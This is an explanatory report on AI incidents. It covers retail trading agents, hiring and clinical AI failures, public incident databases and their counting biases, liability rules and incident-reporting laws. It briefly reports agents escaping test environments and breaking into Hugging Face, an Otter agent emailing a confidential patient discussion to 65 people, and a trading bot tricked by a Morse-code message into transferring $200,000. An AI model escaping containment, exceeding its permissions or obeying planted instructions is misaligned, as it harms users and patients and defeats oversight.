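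Lobstar Wilde was one person's experiment, but in 2026 Robinhood, Public, SoFi, Coinbase and Webull all introduced AI trading agents for retail customers. Their terms generally leave the customer with the risk of a bad trade. Coinbase lets customers limit the agent's capital and the size of each trade. Robinhood gives the agent a separate account and notifies the customer of each trade. A separate account protects the customer's other savings, but the agent can still lose everything in it, as Lobstar Wilde did with its own wallet. A notification may also come too late to stop the trade.

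The Lobstar Wilde case proves that an agent with unrestricted access to a wallet can empty it without a thief, whereas the 55.5 ether lost by another trading agent was stolen. One case is not enough to estimate how often this happens. Lobstar Wilde disclosed its loss on its public X account, but someone whose private agent wastes $2,000 may tell nobody. Robinhood's support staff can compare a customer's instruction with what the agent did. If the company published how often the two differed and the total number of trades, outsiders could calculate an error rate.

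### The exposed applications at McDonald's

The best-known incident involving a recruiting chatbot was mostly an ordinary security failure. Many McDonald's restaurants hire through McHire, a website where a chatbot called Olivia collects applicants' contact details and asks which shifts they can work. Olivia is made by the software company Paradox.ai. In June 2025 two security researchers, Ian Carroll and Sam Curry, found a login page for Paradox.ai's staff and got into an old test account by typing "123456" as both the username and the password.

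The researchers then noticed that each application had a number. When they changed the number in a request to the website, it returned another applicant's details, including their name, email address, phone number and conversation with Olivia. The numbers ran to about 64 million. The researchers told the companies, which fixed the flaw within about a day. Paradox.ai said that nobody had used the test account since 2019 and that it should have shut the account down. It said the researchers had viewed the details of five candidates and that no one else had gained access.

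The two faults were a weak password on a forgotten account and a missing check on whether a user had permission to see a record. Neither involved the AI model. The researchers could have read the applications in the same way if McDonald's had collected them through a plain web form with the same faults. The incident therefore fails the but-for test in Atherton and McGregor's guide, at least as a case of harm caused by AI. The chatbot did affect which data was exposed, because the data included its conversations.

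About 64 million records were open to anyone who found the flaws, but according to Paradox.ai, only the researchers accessed them, and they viewed only five people's details. A headline that gives only the larger figure can therefore make the known intrusion seem much bigger than it was.

*Health care's emerging risk* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes a leak caused by an AI agent's own actions at a hospital in Ontario, Canada. In 2024 an Otter meeting agent, which records and summarises conversations, joined a meeting of physicians through a recurring calendar invitation. It transcribed their discussion of seven patients and emailed a summary to all 65 people on the invitation, some of whom no longer worked at the hospital. Even if the summary was accurate, the failure was that the agent could enter a confidential meeting and share its contents without anyone's approval. The hospital could have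 prevented the leak by blocking unapproved recorders or by removing former staff from the invitation.

A recruiting agent could cause similar harm by emailing one applicant's interview notes to another. If it wrongly skipped someone while searching for candidates, an investigator would need a list of everyone the agent had considered, along with its reasons, to find the mistake.

Many organisations may not know which agents they have. In a survey of 250 health security and AI strategy officials for the security company Imprivata, 28% said their organisation already used AI agents, and another 44% were testing them. The survey also found that 72% of health industry leaders said staff were deploying AI tools or agents without formal IT approval. Imprivata sells products that control access to hospital systems, so it benefits from such findings. But if the 72% figure is even roughly right, some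 hospitals could not count their agents or the mistakes those agents make.

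## What incident databases record and miss

The main public databases of AI incidents are the AI Incident Database, the AIAAIC Repository, the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, and the MIT AI Incident Tracker. They cover every industry and can include failures that the operators of AI agents never publish. But their editors and software work mostly from news, so the databases rarely record a harm that no journalist, court or regulator has described.

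### Collections with human editors

Anyone can start an entry in the AI Incident Database by submitting a source, such as a news article or a court filing. An editor checks that the source describes a specific event in which an AI system contributed to harm or near harm, then searches for an existing entry on that event. If there is one, the editor adds the source as another "report". Otherwise, the editor opens a new numbered incident and writes a neutral summary of about 500 characters. Atherton and McGregor tell editors to treat a later lawsuit, fine or apology as part of the original incident.

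The AI Incident Database held over 750 incidents and more than 3,000 reports in 2024, according to *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024), by Paeth, Atherton and colleagues. By mid-November 2026, the highest incident number on the database's front page was 1828. The number of separate incidents may be slightly lower, because editors retire the numbers of duplicates.

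Editors tag each incident with the developer, the deployer, the people harmed and the systems involved. The database also hosts several classification schemes. One sorts incidents by the type of harm, and another by the system's purpose, its technology and the technical cause of the failure. Sidhu and colleagues found that nobody had applied any scheme to the whole database, so filtering by one leaves out every incident that nobody has classified under it.

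The AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies (AIAAIC) Repository also accepts submissions from the public. It defines an incident as a sudden event that "becomes public" and causes or could cause harm. Read literally, this definition excludes any harm that stays private. The word "sudden" also poorly fits a screening tool that slightly disadvantages older applicants every day for years.

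### Collections that rely on language models

The OECD's monitor uses language models for work that editors do at the AI Incident Database. The news service Event Registry processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. On average, about 1,000 of these events a day concern AI. A small model discards the ones that seem irrelevant, and a larger model sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. The models then classify the individual articles, and the event is given the most common label. Another model writes a summary, adds tags for features such as industry, country and type of harm, and looks for duplicates among the ten most similar existing entries.

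The OECD's monitor collects articles about an event for only four days, and the OECD warns that later articles are likely to become a separate event. A three-year lawsuit could therefore produce several entries. On December 4, 2026, for example, the monitor added an entry on the European Commission's plans to investigate OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had escaped from test environments. Under Atherton and McGregor's guide, such an investigation is a response to the earlier break-ins and does not get a new number.

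The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed about 19,660 incidents and hazards in early December 2026. This total is not a count of harms, since 11 of the first 17 entries were hazards, including a speech by the head of Britain's foreign intelligence service and a warning from Bill Gates to the US Congress.

Some of the labels are also wrong or inconsistent. Two entries from the same day describe the same fall in the price of Bitcoin, set off by investors' fears about AI and cryptography. One is tagged for economic harm to the general public, and the other has no harm tag. In another entry, bank staff and police in Taiwan stopped an 81-year-old man from sending money to a fraudster who had used AI-generated images. The monitor labelled this an incident, although the OECD's definition requires actual harm. It gave the same label to a claim that an AI model had replaced most of a company's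 programmers, even though the OECD's explanation of the label describes the claim as anonymous and unverified.

The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to classify reports from the AI Incident Database. It gathers no cases of its own, so adding the two totals would count the same incidents twice. The model rates the severity of ten types of harm, assigns a risk level under the EU AI Act, and records the cause. It also places each incident in one of seven risk domains and one of 24 subdomains.

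MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a test of this method. Two people with backgrounds in AI research independently classified ten incidents, then agreed on a joint answer for each. Before they conferred, their agreement was 0.31 for severity and 0.56 for the EU risk level, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Several models matched or beat the human score for severity, but that score was low. For the EU risk level, four of the eight models agreed with the joint answers less often than chance would predict.

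The researchers then rewrote the instructions, and Claude Opus 4.6 matched the human level of agreement on all five schemes. This result is probably optimistic because the test used the same ten incidents they had used to improve the instructions. They plan a larger test with new cases. Until then, a chart of "severe" AI incidents built from the tracker depends on judgements on which two experts would often disagree.

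### What a rise in entries can mean

The number of AI incidents recorded in the OECD's database rose by almost 50% between April and October 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025). One possible explanation is that AI systems became more dangerous, but there are at least three others.

Incidents may have risen because people used AI more. If use doubled while incidents rose by 50%, incidents per use would have fallen by a quarter.

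Incident counts may also have risen because journalists wrote more about AI. The OECD notes that incidents seem to be getting more media attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news. Suppose the monitor finds 10 incidents among 1,000 AI events a day, and a year later finds 15 among 2,000. The count rises by 50%, while the share falls from 1% to 0.75%. A falling share suggests that growing coverage of AI accounts for part of the rise. It doesn't prove that AI became safer, because the amount of AI news is a poor measure of AI use.

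The monitor's method can also change. Until November 2024 it used an older type of classifier, which scored only 57% on a test of identifying the type of harm, according to OECD's *Event Registry data*. The OECD has been reclassifying older entries, but comparisons between counts from before and after the switch are unreliable until that is finished. The switch came five months before April 2025, so it does not directly explain the 50% rise, but smaller adjustments could have contributed. For example, if 10 of 1,000 daily events are real incidents or hazards and the models wrongly accept 1% of the other 990, the count roughly doubles.

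The total can even fall. The OECD's list had about 17,629 entries when the newest was dated September 14, 2026, but about 17,048 when the newest was dated September 16. This drop of 581 presumably came from corrections or mergers. The list then grew by about 33 entries a day until early December, so the drop equaled more than two weeks of new entries.

Booth (2026) reports in TIME that incidents in the AI Incident Database also rose by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, and that 2025 had passed the 2024 total by October. This only weakly confirms the OECD's trend, because both collections depend heavily on the news. Our World in Data also notes in *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) that editors keep adding incidents to past years.

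An editor's choice of what to research can also increase the number of recorded incidents. The database added 101 incidents from August to October 2025 (Atherton, 2025, *AI Incident Roundup*). Atherton counted 108 in the next three months, then 109, then 148 from May to July 2026. In that last period, Atherton noticed AI-generated videos about Kosovo's election and worked backwards through older local coverage. At least 15 of the 148 new incidents concern Kosovo, which has fewer than two million people. Without those 15, the increase over the previous three months would have been 22% instead of 36%.

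### Healthcare, finance, hiring and agents

Atherton sorts new incidents into broad groups, which give a rough idea of how often each subject appears:

| Group | February–April 2026 | May–July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All new incidents | 109 | 148 |
| Scams using synthetic media or impersonation | 22 | 27 |
| AI agents and workflow failures | 7 | Counted with cybersecurity |
| Cybersecurity and malicious use | 5 | Counted with agents |
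| Agents and cybersecurity together | 12 | 11 |
| Employment, pricing and profiling | No such group | 5 |

The 7 incidents in the first agent group can't be compared directly with the 11 in the second, because the second group also includes cybersecurity. With cybersecurity counted in both, the total fell from 12 to 11. Even this comparison depends on the cutoff, because Atherton left several agent incidents from late July for the next roundup.

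Only one of the five incidents in the employment and pricing group, the case against Eightfold, concerns scoring job applicants. The database has no healthcare group. It puts surgical navigation systems in with robotaxis and delivery robots, and lists fake videos of doctors selling miracle cures alongside other scams.

The OECD tags entries by industry, but the tags can mislead. Five of the 18 newest entries in early December had the finance and insurance tag: the two Bitcoin entries, the attempted fraud in Taiwan, new Chinese rules on insider trading, and a $10 million fund to protect cryptocurrency from AI. None describes an AI agent making a bad trade. None of the 18 had the healthcare tag, but an earlier OECD entry, *Rubrik Research Warns of Security Gaps*, has it because a security company warned that agents could cause problems in sectors such as healthcare. Entries about hiring are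 even harder to find because the monitor's older scheme grouped job applicants with employees.

Financial losses are also much easier to notice than unfair rejections. In May 2026 someone on X reportedly used a message in Morse code to make a trading bot linked to the chatbot Grok transfer $200,000 in tokens. The owner of a wallet can see that money is missing, and the press is likely to report a loss that large. A rejected applicant gets only a form email, so incidents involving hiring software tend to enter the databases after a lawsuit or a leak. The Eightfold incident is dated January 2026, when two applicants sued, although any secret scoring must have begun earlier.

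Suppose trading agents cause 20 losses in a year and half of them reach the news, while hiring tools wrongly reject 5,000 people and only one case in 1,000 reaches the news. A database built from news reports would contain 10 trading incidents and 5 hiring incidents, even though wrongful rejections were 250 times as common as trading losses.

An incident database may count a widely reported hiring case only once. AI Incident Database's *Enterprise AI systems* lists an experimental Amazon recruiting tool that allegedly favoured men as one incident with 34 reports. The number of reports measures press coverage, and neither figure measures how many women the tool affected.

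### The TruDi cases in two databases

MAUDE reports link the TruDi surgical navigation system to injuries in at least ten people. The system also appears in the AI Incident Database, which has one incident for a stroke after an operation in May 2023 and another for a stroke after sinus surgery in 2022, in which a navigation system allegedly gave faulty guidance. Atherton's summary of the 2022 incident does not name the system, but the details match the case of the other patient who sued over TruDi.

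The two databases differ because MAUDE relies mainly on manufacturers' mandatory reports, while the AI Incident Database depends on what becomes public. Both patients in its entries had filed lawsuits, and both entries were added in 2026, years after the operations. The other eight or more injuries were in MAUDE, but an editor who looked only for news stories about individual patients would probably have missed them.

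The databases also label incidents differently. MAUDE classifies a report as a malfunction, an injury or a death, while the AI Incident Database describes an alleged harm and names the parties. Its editors could have recorded the second stroke as a "variant" of the first, since the system and the harm were apparently the same, which would have left one main incident instead of two. A researcher who added up the entries in both databases would probably count both strokes twice, and might also count TruDi failures that had nothing to do with AI.

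### Reports from hospital staff

Near misses in hospitals rarely become news. The AI Incident Database includes an exception, a reported case from February 2026 in which an apparently AI-generated alert for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, prompted staff to give intravenous fluids to a dialysis patient. Such patients often cannot get rid of extra fluid, but a clinician intervened in time.

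In August 2026 the patient-safety organisation ECRI added a route for reporting suspected AI errors to its Problem Reporting Network, which has collected reports of problems with medical devices since 1972 (Taylor, 2026, *ECRI expands reporting network to AI errors*). The network is free and confidential, and staff can also report AI errors they catch before they reach a patient. The new route can cover AI scribes and chatbots, which mostly fall outside the FDA's reporting rules.

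ECRI's clinical and engineering experts investigate each report and tell the person who sent it what they found. If they identify a safety risk, they can warn manufacturers, hospitals and regulators. The ability to investigate is a major advantage over a database built from news, whose editors usually cannot ask a nurse which software version was running or what the screen displayed. However, outsiders cannot check confidential reports as they can a news article, and the network depends on busy staff choosing to report incidents.

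Staff also have to recognise the error. ECRI surveyed 124 people, mostly managers responsible for quality, safety, risk or compliance. In the past year, 31% had encountered an AI output they believed was wrong or misleading, 34% had not, and 35% were unsure. 9% (about 11 people) said an AI error had reached a patient or affected a decision about care. The survey is too small to give a national rate, but it suggests that many people responsible for safety do not know whether their AI tools are making mistakes.

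### How people and monitors detect failures

Automated monitors can detect some failures that staff overlook, but they miss many others. Yan and colleagues (2025), cited by Sidhu and colleagues, found that people rather than automated monitors had reported 38.3% of the incidents they studied in generative AI cloud services. A company that relied only on its monitors might have learned of these human-reported incidents late or not at all.

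The proportion could be very different in medicine or hiring. Customers notice and complain when a cloud service stops working, but when an AI scribe leaves an allergy out of a note, the software may be running normally and the patient may never read the note. The 38.3% also covers only incidents that a person or monitoring system detected.

A hospital or employer can look for unreported errors by checking a random sample of cases, whether or not anyone complained. If doctors compared 500 AI-written notes with recordings and found 10 serious errors, only one of which staff had reported, the hospital would know that its reporting system was missing most of them. Sidhu and colleagues point out that mature high-risk industries routinely monitor near misses, but no widely used system does this for AI.

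### Research that the databases can support

Researchers can use incident databases to prove that a kind of failure can happen outside a laboratory. One well-documented case of a trading bot following a stranger's instructions is enough to justify testing other bots for the same weakness. Researchers can also compare cases to find recurring causes or study how companies responded. Wang and colleagues used public records this way to examine the roles people held in agent failures.

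The databases also provide useful evidence about press coverage. OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts the monitor's records into 14 themes and tracks whether each theme's share of coverage is growing, shrinking or coming and going. This is a sound use of the data because the monitor measures news coverage.

Incident databases don't record how much AI is used, so they cannot show which industry or company is safest. Sean McGregor, who launched the AI Incident Database, told Bloomberg Government that people trust aviation more because the government records accidents and knows how safe flying is per mile. Few companies publish the usage figures needed to calculate a similar rate for AI.

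In principle, researchers could estimate how many incidents the databases miss by comparing two of them. Suppose one lists 100 incidents, another lists 80, and 40 appear in both. The first contains half of the second's incidents, so if the lists are independent, it probably contains about half of all incidents, for a total of around 200. But if both lists draw on the same newspapers, they will overlap more. With 60 shared incidents, the estimate would drop to about 133, even if the true total were 200. ECRI's reports would make a better second list because they come from hospital staff, although confidentiality would make the cases harder to match. Errors that neither journalists nor staff could have noticed would still be missing from both lists and from the estimate.

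## Who is held responsible

Laws and contracts determine whether the developer or the deployer of an AI system must pay for harm it causes. An incident database can name both, but being named there doesn't make either of them liable. An AI agent can't pay, because the law does not treat it as a person who can own money or be sued, so the loss falls on a person or an organisation. If no legal claim succeeds, the victim bears it.

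### Four legal routes

Suppose a hospital's AI agent orders ten times the correct dose of a drug, a doctor approves the order, and the drug injures the patient. The patient could sue the doctor for professional negligence. She would have to prove that the doctor owed her a duty of care, that a reasonably careful doctor would have acted differently, and that the mistake caused her injury. Approving the order without reading it would probably fall below the standard of a reasonably careful doctor. Her claim would be weaker if most careful doctors would have missed the error too.

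An employer usually has to pay for the negligence of its employees at work, so the patient could often sue the hospital as well. A similar rule can make a business (the "principal") liable for people who act on its behalf (its "agents" in the legal sense). Neither rule fits an AI agent well, because the law generally treats software as a tool that cannot be negligent. If the AI agent had sent the order without a doctor's approval, the patient's lawyer would have to find a careless human decision, such as the hospital's choice to let it order that drug unsupervised.

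Under strict product liability, a manufacturer must pay for injuries caused by a defect in its product, however careful it was. American courts have not settled whether software counts as a product for this purpose, but the EU has decided that it does.

Contracts can then shift the cost between companies. If a hospital pays a patient $1 million and its contract caps the developer's liability at the $50,000 annual fee, the hospital can recover at most $50,000 from the developer. The contract does not normally limit the patient's own claim, because she never signed it.

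### Why clinicians and hospitals usually pay

In most US states, healthcare providers are liable if something goes wrong while they are using an AI tool, according to Brian Anderson, head of the Coalition for Health AI (Tanner 2026, *The liability battle over medical AI is coming*). The rule follows from older malpractice law, in which the clinician examines the patient, holds the licence and makes the final decision.

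Japan takes a similar position. A 2018 notice from its health ministry defined AI as a tool that assists physicians, who keep final responsibility for the diagnosis. *Legal liability of physicians and new governance in the AI era* tests this position with a hypothetical case in which a physician suspects an abnormality on a scan but withdraws the finding because the AI detects nothing. If the physician was right the first time, the tool made the diagnosis worse, yet the physician is still responsible. The paper questions whether "tool" is still an adequate description of AI that influences physicians' decisions so much.

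The American Medical Association (AMA), which represents doctors, argues that liability should follow the party best placed to understand an AI tool's risks and prevent harm. Its members would benefit from a rule that shifted some liability to developers, but this principle would not always protect them, because a doctor is well placed to notice errors such as a tenfold overdose in a short order. Other risks may be known only to the developer, such as a model having been trained on too few scans of children.

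Anderson described a "standoff" in 2026 between hospitals and the leading AI companies over who will control AI agents and who will be responsible for them. Hospitals fear that an agent could leave their protected systems and expose patients' records. OpenAI's agents had broken out of a test environment in July, though with some safeguards switched off. Control and responsibility are connected because a hospital that has to pay for an agent's mistakes will want the power to inspect and restrict it.

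### Doctronic's insurance

Anderson also said that Utah was considering shared liability, and that Doctronic, the company testing AI prescription renewals there, had obtained malpractice insurance. He thought this might be a sign that more technology companies would accept part of the liability.

Doctronic is unusual, however, because it is both developer and healthcare provider. It builds the chatbot and employs the physicians who review its work, so a patient has no separate hospital to sue. Doctronic's insurance is therefore weak evidence that a company that only supplies a model would agree to pay for a hospital's mistakes.

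Malpractice insurance pays, up to the policy's limit, when the insured company is legally responsible. This makes a patient who wins a case more likely to receive the money, but the insurance doesn't settle who is liable.

### How mock jurors assign blame

Few malpractice cases reach a jury. Most end in settlements, which lawyers negotiate partly by predicting what a jury would think.

In a 2026 mock-jury study, participants read about a patient who had a brain scan for a suspected stroke. An AI system flagged bleeding in the brain, but the radiologist missed it. The patient then received a clot-dissolving drug, which made the bleeding worse and caused irreversible injury. Participants sided with the patient less often when the radiologist had examined the scan both before and after seeing the AI's result (a "double read") than when the radiologist had examined it only once, with the AI's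 result (AJMC, *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability*, 2026).

The mistake and the injury were the same in both versions, so participants may have given the radiologist credit for extra effort. A hospital could therefore lower its legal risk by adopting double reads even if they caught no more bleeds. Brian Sheppard, a law professor and co-author, said such findings can help hospitals decide which AI products to buy, how doctors should use them and whether to settle a case (Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*). But the AI was right in this scenario, so the result does not show how jurors would divide the blame if it had missed the bleeding too.

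*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* describes another experiment, in which participants, including German physicians and members of the public, read about a patient with ovarian cancer who was harmed by chemotherapy. The story varied whether the AI recommended a standard or nonstandard dose and whether the physician accepted or rejected the recommendation.

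According to the paper, following the AI's advice can reduce a physician's liability. If real juries react like the people in the online survey, doctors have a legal reason to accept advice they doubt, which would make human review less useful. However, the survey respondents did not hear from lawyers or expert witnesses or have to reach a verdict together.

### Who pays for a trading agent's mistake

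In retail trading, contracts put most of the risk on the customer. Finder compared the published terms of several platforms:

| Platform | Who bears the risk | Main built-in limits |
|---|---|---|
| Robinhood | The customer assumes all risk for the agent's trades | The agent can trade only in a separate account |
| Public | The customer must judge whether a strategy is suitable and check the instructions | The customer approves each agent before it starts |
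| SoFi (Composer) | The investor is responsible for the final decision on every trade | The customer sets the rules in advance and can test them on past prices |
| Coinbase | The customer takes full responsibility for trading | The agent has a separate sub-account, and the customer can limit its capital, assets and trade sizes |

Only Coinbase lists a limit on the size of each trade among its protections, the kind of control that would have limited Lobstar Wilde's accidental transfer. Public requires approval before the agent starts, which may not stop a bad trade a month later.

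Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview* states that Robinhood does not accept responsibility for losses from an agent's decisions. It warns that agents can misinterpret instructions and may be difficult to stop in real time. An agent can trade without confirmation if the customer has told it to act without asking. According to Finder, agents built inside Robinhood's own app need approval for each trade by default.

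The separate account limits what the agent can trade, but a connected agent can still read the balances, account numbers and order history of all the customer's Robinhood accounts. The customer also assumes the risk of how an outside AI provider uses this data. Robinhood warns that some complex options strategies can lose more than the original investment, so a customer who gives the agent $2,000 could lose more than that if it is allowed to use them.

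Investor-protection insurance does not cover market losses from an agent's trades. The Securities Investor Protection Corporation (SIPC), a US nonprofit, covers customers' missing assets when a brokerage firm fails, up to $500,000 per customer, including at most $250,000 in cash. If an agent spends $10,000 on shares that then fall by 60%, the customer still owns the shares, now worth $4,000, and nothing is missing from the account. If the broker then failed and the shares disappeared, SIPC could help replace them, but it would not restore the $6,000 already lost. Cryptocurrency held through Robinhood has no SIPC protection.

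Relatively few people face this risk so far. The Information reports that Robinhood customers had opened more than 70,000 agent accounts by early July 2026, about one for every 400 customers. Some were using them mainly for research. But banks are taking a similar position. JPMorgan Chase warned in October that customers who give an AI agent their login details will bear any resulting losses, according to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026).

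### Employers and the vendors of hiring software

An employer is generally responsible for discrimination in its own hiring, even if it bought the software that screened the applicants. After the ruling in *Mobley v. Workday*, the vendor may be liable too if employers delegated part of the hiring decision to it. A contract can require one company to reimburse the other, but it cannot take away an applicant's right to bring a discrimination claim. Applicants often cannot tell which company rejected them, so they may not know whom to sue.

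### What changes in the EU

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) replaces rules from 1985 and covers products that companies place on the market or put into service from December 9, 2026. It treats software, including AI systems that people use over the internet, as a product. The developer counts as the manufacturer, as does a company that sells the software under its own name. A hospital that builds an agent for its own use can also count as a manufacturer. Free and open-source software is exempt if its makers supply it outside any commercial activity.

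An injured person must prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but she doesn't have to prove that the developer was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Warning users that the AI may make mistakes does not by itself make a defective product safe.

The directive also makes a defect and its link to the harm easier to prove. Suppose a prescription agent in Europe renews a blood thinner for a patient with a recorded stomach ulcer, and she bleeds. If she presents a plausible claim, the court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, such as the activity log. If the developer does not, the court must presume that the agent was defective. It must presume the same if the agent lacked a logging function legally required to prevent this kind of harm. If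 the system is so complex that proof would be excessively difficult, she only has to show that a defect, or its link to the bleeding, is likely. The developer can try to rebut these presumptions.

A developer that still controls its software remains liable for defects that arise later through updates or machine learning. It cannot exclude or limit its liability to the injured person by contract, and it must pay in full even if someone else, such as a hacker, contributed to the harm. If several companies are liable, the injured person can claim the whole amount from any of them, and that company can then try to recover a share from the others.

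One defence that could matter a great deal for AI lets a developer escape liability if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced knowledge available while the product was under its control. Yet the directive's introduction says that a company which designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm. Courts will have to decide how to reconcile the two when a language model does something that no test had revealed.

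### Losses that the directive leaves out

The directive covers injury, damage to property and the destruction of personal data, but many of the harms that AI agents cause are of other kinds:

| Harm | Can the victim claim under the directive? |
|---|---|
| A defective agent renews a dangerous drug and the patient bleeds | Yes |
| A defective agent permanently deletes someone's family photographs | Yes, if this causes a loss that can be compensated |
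| A trading agent buys the wrong shares | No, because the loss is purely financial |
| A screening tool rejects applicants because of their age | No, because discrimination is excluded |
| An agent emails a patient's file to a stranger | No, because a breach of privacy is excluded |

Victims in the last three cases may still have claims under other laws. But the directive's ban on excluding liability would not affect terms like Robinhood's, because the ban applies only to losses that the directive covers. Courts may also have to decide whether a chatbot's bad medical advice counts as a product defect or as information, since AI systems are products but information is not.

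The directive probably wouldn't have helped the victims of the 2026 break-ins by OpenAI's agents either. Only individuals can claim compensation under it, and Hugging Face, one of the victims, is a company. A developer also has a defence if it never placed the product on the market or put it into service, which may protect companies whose agents escape during testing.

The European Commission proposed separate rules on AI liability in 2022 but withdrew them in 2025. In October 2026, Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for a new law, which the Dutch Green Kim van Sparrentak wanted to cover testing and development (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). Arba Kokalari, a centre-right Swedish member, replied that the EU AI Act is already a full rulebook. But the Act mainly sets rules for companies on making and using AI safely.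 It doesn't replace a liability law, because it gives victims no general right to compensation.

### Which countries are ready

An EU directive generally takes effect between private parties only through national laws, and many governments were late in passing them. In August 2026, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) listed three countries that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), 12 with draft laws, seven that had taken first steps and five with no known progress.

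Germany's parliament passed its new product liability law in October, according to *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). By late November, neither Austria nor Bulgaria had sent a bill to parliament, though Austria had published a draft, according to Wolf Theiss' *EU Product Liability Directive Tracker 2026* (2026). Bulgaria's draft would apply to products sold from the directive's deadline onwards, even if parliament passes it after that date.

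The law will also differ somewhat between countries. Finland does not plan to allow the defence for undiscoverable defects, while Germany keeps it for most products. Products already on the market stay under the old rules unless they are later changed so substantially that they count as new. It will therefore take some time for court rulings to show how the directive works for AI.

### Whether the deployer should always pay

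Always making the deployer pay has practical advantages. A patient knows which hospital treated her but may not know who built its software. The hospital also decides where to use an agent and what it may do without approval. Controls set by the deployer can prevent harm whatever the model does, as a block on large baskets of shares would have done at Citigroup.

The main objection is that a hospital cannot repair a fault in someone else's model. Suppose the same fault injures one patient a year at each of 200 hospitals, at a cost of $100,000 per injury, or $20 million a year in total. The developer could fix the fault for $2 million, while extra checks would cost each hospital $150,000 a year.

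If the hospitals always pay for the injuries, each one saves money by accepting them instead of adding the checks. The developer then has little financial reason to fix the fault, whereas it would have a strong one if it had to pay. The hospitals could in theory contribute $10,000 each toward the repair, but a hospital that has seen one injury may not know that 199 others have had the same problem.

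A rule that the developer always pays for harm gives hospitals less financial reason to use an agent safely. If a hospital switches off an allergy check to save time, the developer may not know, and the hospital has little financial reason to switch it back on. The developer could design the agent not to run without the check, but it cannot anticipate every way a hospital might misuse its product.

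A small study of 17 Chinese disputes over AI in children's medicine suggests that neither rule would fit most cases. *Research on intellectual property rights and legal liability definition* attributes seven disputes to faults in the algorithm, seven to improper use by hospitals, two to biased training data and one to several causes. It also concludes that liability fell on the wrong party in 11 of the 17. These numbers are rough, partly because the paper counts only 12 disputes over misdiagnosis but gives a cause of misdiagnosis for all 17.

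The AMA's principle works better than a fixed rule in both hypothetical cases, but applying it requires knowing what went wrong. A patient shouldn't have to wait while a hospital and a developer argue about an activity log. If both contributed to her injury, it would be fairer to let her claim the full amount from either one and let them divide the cost afterwards. This would work only if the logs survive and the hospital's contract doesn't prevent it from recovering the developer's share.

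Sharing liability could also make people less careful. *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis* describes a concern that when several parties are responsible, clinicians may feel less accountable and check an AI system's advice less thoroughly. A hospital could reduce this risk by making a named clinician responsible for each check, even if the developer pays part of the damages.

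Making the user of an AI agent pay for the harm it causes is hardest to justify in retail trading, where the user is often a private individual. A hospital can negotiate with the developer, buy insurance and hire experts to examine the agent's logs. A Robinhood customer can choose how much money to give an agent and when to disconnect it, but must accept the company's standard terms and cannot fix the model.

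## Reporting duties now in force

Liability law helps only victims who find out that an AI system harmed them. Reporting laws require companies to tell an authority about certain events, even if no one sues. As of July 2025, only China and the EU had such laws for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*. California's law took effect in January 2026, and New York's and Illinois's will follow in early 2027. These state laws apply to the companies that build the largest models, not to the clinics, brokers and employers that use them. Finance has older rules, which cover technical failures whether or not AI caused them.

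| Rule | Who reports | To whom | Deadline | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models | EU AI Office | "Without undue delay" | In force |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Developers of high-risk AI systems | Usually national authorities | 2, 10 or 15 days | In effect delayed until December 2027 or August 2028 |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of the largest models | State Office of Emergency Services | 15 days (24 hours, to an appropriate authority, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury) | In force |
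| New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 | Developers of the largest models | State authorities | 72 hours | Start in early 2027 |
| Regulation SCI (US) | Stock exchanges, clearing agencies and large trading venues | SEC | Immediately, with a written notice within 24 hours | In force |
| DORA (EU) | Banks, brokers, insurers and other financial firms | Their financial regulator | 4 hours after classing an incident as major, and at most 24 hours after discovering it | In force |

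### Article 73 and high-risk systems

The EU AI Act puts its strictest product rules on "high-risk" systems. Examples in the European Commission's *AI Act* include AI safety components for robot-assisted surgery and software that sorts CVs. Under Article 73, the developer of such a system must report any serious incident to the authorities of the country where it happened.

A serious incident is one in which an AI system directly or indirectly causes death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. DLA Piper (2025), a law firm, points out that the Act leaves many of these terms vague or undefined. Near misses do not count, so if a pharmacist catches a dangerous dose before the patient takes it, the developer does not have to report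 it.

The developer must report as soon as it establishes that its system caused the incident or is reasonably likely to have caused it. *Article 73* also sets final deadlines, which start when the developer or, in some cases, the deployer becomes aware of the incident. The limit is 2 days for a disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 days for a death and 15 days for other serious incidents. The 2-day limit also applies to a "widespread infringement", which roughly means a breach of EU law that harms people in several member states.

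Suppose an AI system that prioritises emergency calls ranks a heart attack as minor, and the caller dies. If the developer learns of the death on March 1 and suspects its system was the cause, it must report by March 11, even if it has not confirmed this. It can send an incomplete report first and complete it later.

The developer must then investigate and correct the problem. It must tell the authorities before changing the system in a way that could affect a later inquiry into the causes. A similar rule for general-purpose models might have let METR's researchers replay the main model's part in the Hugging Face break-in.

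For medical devices, Article 73 requires developers to report only breaches of fundamental rights, because separate device rules already cover injuries. The same limit applies to some other high-risk systems, such as credit-scoring tools, if their developers already have equivalent reporting duties under EU law.

A company that fails to report can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. For a company with a turnover of €2 billion, the maximum would be €60 million.

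### The delayed start

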